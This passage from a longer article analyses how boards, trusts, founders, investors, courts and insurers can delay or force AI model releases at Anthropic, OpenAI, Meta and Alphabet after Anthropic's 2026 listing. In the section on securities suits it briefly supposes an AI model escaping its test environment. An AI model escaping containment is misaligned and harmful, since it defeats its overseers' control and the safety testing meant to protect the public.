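Outside that exception, the trust works through the directors it chooses. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. This seems to conflict with Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report that describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Both accounts could be true if the trust blocks decisions indirectly. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify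 the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trust's chosen directors time to object.

If the chief executive wants to release a model and the trust's four directors want to wait, those four can outvote the other three, order a delay and dismiss him if he disobeys. The founders can't remove the four in an ordinary shareholder vote. The same four directors could also end a delay that the chief executive wanted, unless the trust replaced them with more cautious people.

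The trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats, as Sharma and Zinner (2026) point out in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Without that approval, it can fill only three of the seven seats and loses its majority.

The trust has already lost its board majority because of an empty seat. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) notes that this left three directors on each side and that the chief executive could break ties. For about five months, a body created to be able to overrule management could not have done so if the board had split along those lines. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing a replacement. The delay suggests that the trustees saw no urgent conflict, or that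 they weren't treating their majority as an emergency brake.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. A board can always take over such a decision, but someone has to tell the board about it first.

### The trustees and how others can overrule them

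*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they lose no money if its share price falls. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote.

Anthropic's trustees are less independent of the founders than of investors, because the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier said this could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must also give the board's nominating committee advance notice of new appointments. Anthropic has used an exemption for companies with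 a controlling owner to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

Mowshowitz made a different complaint after reading the first prospectus, describing the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. In October the trust had four members and an empty fifth seat. None of the four had made a career in AI safety. Neil Shah runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. But the trust's main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may know more than most engineers about defending an unpopular decision. The trust can also demand outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, though the trustees still have to recognize when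 a reassuring report is wrong.

The most serious criticism is that shareholders can overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the details were public, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* defended this as a failsafe for an experimental institution. That defense is fair, because trustees pick their own successors, and without a failsafe nobody outside the trust could remove them if they became incompetent or worse. But shareholders could also use this power against good trustees.

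The charter gives the trust some protection. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examines an earlier version, found that changing the trust's powers also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the trust's four directors. In the September 2026 version, according to loops, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any way to bypass the trustees therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic published the following month.

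Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. If so, outside investors can't remove it by themselves, which answers the essay's original worry. But OpenAI's employees and investors defeated its board in 2023 with no formal right to do so, while Anthropic's employees and founders would have a lawful procedure for overruling the trust. Employees who own shares also have some of the same interests as investors. If a long pause threatened the value of their stock just before they could sell it, they might help the founders overrule the trust. But employees who had joined because of safety might refuse, which would protect the trust from the founders.

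Few people can sue if someone breaks the trust agreement. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can do so only if together they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. By a rough count of Class A shares, that is $70 billion to $80 billion of stock at the offer price, compared with $2 million to sue over the PBC duty. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. These limits keep investors from harassing the trust with lawsuits, but if the trustees and the founders quietly agreed to ignore the agreement, hardly anyone could object in court.

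### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms both powers, Stokel-Walker reports. Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors and has no comparable power over a particular release.

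Delaware's attorney general added a condition that goes beyond PBC law. When the directors of OpenAI's business decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, Anthropic's directors may weigh the $15 billion cost to shareholders against the public's safety, while OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard that cost.

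A public official can enforce these conditions, so they don't depend on a shareholder with the right motives. But an attorney general's office has many other responsibilities and few people who could tell whether a model is safe. Their effect also depends on who decides what counts as a safety question. For example, a choice between three and six weeks of testing could appear in the board papers as part of the launch schedule.

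The foundation's weakness is that many of its directors also serve on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are meant to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

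The OpenAI Foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI, which was worth $130 billion in October 2025. A six-week delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1.1% would therefore have cost the foundation about $1.4 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in Anthropic. OpenAI's overseers thus have more power than Anthropic's, but also more reason to care about the share price.

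As at Anthropic, management decides first. An internal group assesses the risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The committee has to notice a problem and intervene. A chief executive who expects it to intervene may delay the model himself, so the committee's power can affect a release without being visibly used.

### Founders who control the votes

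The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with ten votes each, and neither company has a trust or foundation above its board. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its stock, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. Other investors can't outvote them on any decision, including a delay.

Such control protects whatever the founder wants to do. Shareholders couldn't remove Zuckerberg for holding back a model for a year or for skipping the tests. Anthropic's Class F share also protects both cautious and reckless decisions. The main difference is that a founder who becomes reckless at Anthropic still faces four directors he didn't choose.

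Founders who hold voting control can still be swayed by investors. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging Meta to cut jobs and spend less on virtual reality. Days later Meta reported weak results, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Within two weeks Zuckerberg had announced 11,000 layoffs. Weak advertising sales might have led him to cut jobs anyway, and those sales and the falling share price probably influenced him more than the letter did. Still, shareholders who had no chance of winning a vote got part of what they asked for.

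Investors don't seem to demand much compensation for losing their votes. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares of technology companies that listed with multiple classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares of those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves returns, because founders of promising companies are able to insist on keeping control. But it suggests that a developer can sell shares to investors without giving them a say in its safety decisions.

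KSL reports that under Anthropic's plan for the time after its founders, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share disappears. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board at a time, and they couldn't win a majority even over several elections as long as the trust keeps its share.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for a process that makes companies less ethical than most of their shareholders want. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting a river, and most of its shareholders approve. A bidder who intends to pollute can offer a higher price for the shares. A small shareholder knows her decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so she may as well take the money. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins, even though the shareholders would have voted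 against the pollution.

An AI developer that delays models for safety is vulnerable to the same kind of takeover bid. Anthropic's structure protects well against this, because a buyer could acquire every publicly traded share and still not control the board.

A company can drift toward profit even without a takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, examined this risk at OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that their structures were unlikely to withstand the pressure for profit. Both companies depend on investors, suppliers of computing power and scarce researchers, all of whom can push for growth without casting a vote. The way OpenAI's board lost in 2023 supports this view.

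The special share classes can still help, because a chief executive has one less reason to avoid ordering a six-week delay if no investor can dismiss him for it. The share classes help much less if he and his colleagues gradually come to see the company's growth as the best way to serve its mission. The directors appointed by the trust may come to agree, and then no one has to overrule the trust.

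### Investors who ask for more safety

Some investors want developers to be more careful, and they face the same barriers. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. Each proposal won between 16% and 18% of the votes. If Zuckerberg cast all of his 61% of Meta's votes against the proposal there, more than two-fifths of the remaining votes supported it. That year, trade union proposals for reports on the use of AI won about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix, neither of which has a controlling founder.

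That is a lot of support for proposals that management opposed. But investors were asking for reports, which cost little, and the proposals concerned misinformation, jobs and ethics rather than catastrophic accidents. The votes don't show that the same investors would accept a delayed product. Such proposals are also usually advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass.

At Anthropic, a shareholder proposal can't pass unless the founders support it or disagree among themselves. Someone who bought shares at the listing may also have to wait before submitting one. The rules in force in 2025 required a shareholder to have held $25,000 of stock for at least a year, or smaller amounts for longer. In autumn 2025, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission suggested that Delaware companies might be able to exclude advisory proposals altogether.

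Courts give cautious investors somewhat more leverage. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, a similar suit settled for $237.5 million. An AI developer's directors could face such a suit if they never asked about dangerous capabilities. But the duty is to have a system and pay attention to it, so directors who receive a worrying report, discuss it and approve the release have probably done enough.

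Shareholders can also sue for damages if a company misleads them about a risk and the share price falls when the truth comes out. An appeals court allowed such a case against Facebook to proceed on the theory that the company had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already happened. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2024. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warned investors that a model "could" escape its test environment after one already had.

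Securities suits encourage honesty more than safety. A company can protect itself by disclosing that its models may cause a catastrophe, then continue developing them. In most AI-related securities cases so far, investors have complained that a company exaggerated its abilities or its sales, not that it endangered the public. Shareholders can recover only their own losses, so the damages in even a successful suit exclude most of the harm to everyone else.

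Insurers could be stricter, because they pay when something goes wrong and can demand precautions before agreeing to cover it. Fire insurers have done this with sprinklers. With AI, some insurers have instead chosen not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to directors' liability coverage.

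An insurance exclusion leaves the company and its directors to pay for an accident themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. It also removes an outsider who might have inspected the company's safeguards. Even when developers find insurance, the cover is small compared with the risks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, less than a thousandth of the $500 billion shareholder loss in the earlier example. An insurer with so little at stake has no reason to spend heavily on checking a frontier model.

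### A missed revenue target

Sharma asks what would happen if the safety team wanted more time when customers were expecting a model and the company had already reserved the computers. He proposes three tests: someone must have clear authority to impose a pause, the company must be able to afford one lasting 90 days, and managers who bypass the rules must face consequences.

Anthropic could easily afford to pause. Even if it sold nothing for 90 days, it would lose about $17 billion at the third-quarter pace, or 7% of the cash it had after the listing. It is less clear who has final authority over a pause. Management and the board can each order a delay, but Sharma wants to know how they and the trust would settle a disagreement. The consequences of defying a pause are even less clear. Four directors could dismiss a chief executive who released a model against their wishes, but the model would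 already be in use, and thieves or careless customers might have done irreversible damage with it.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argued in June that the trust's growing powers concerned models Anthropic had already built, and that the prospectus would show whether anyone independent could stop the company from building the next one. The essay treated the trust as the last place such authority might exist. According to the prospectus, the trust has no direct power to stop the company and can only choose directors who do. When Anthropic put off training a model in November, its chief executive announced and defended the decision himself, so the delay did not show whether the directors could have forced it on him.

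The delay also came before Anthropic had reported any results as a listed company. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, its managers will soon have to explain the cost to analysts in its first annual results. The trust's directors may then have to choose, for the first time, between the safety work and a revenue forecast.
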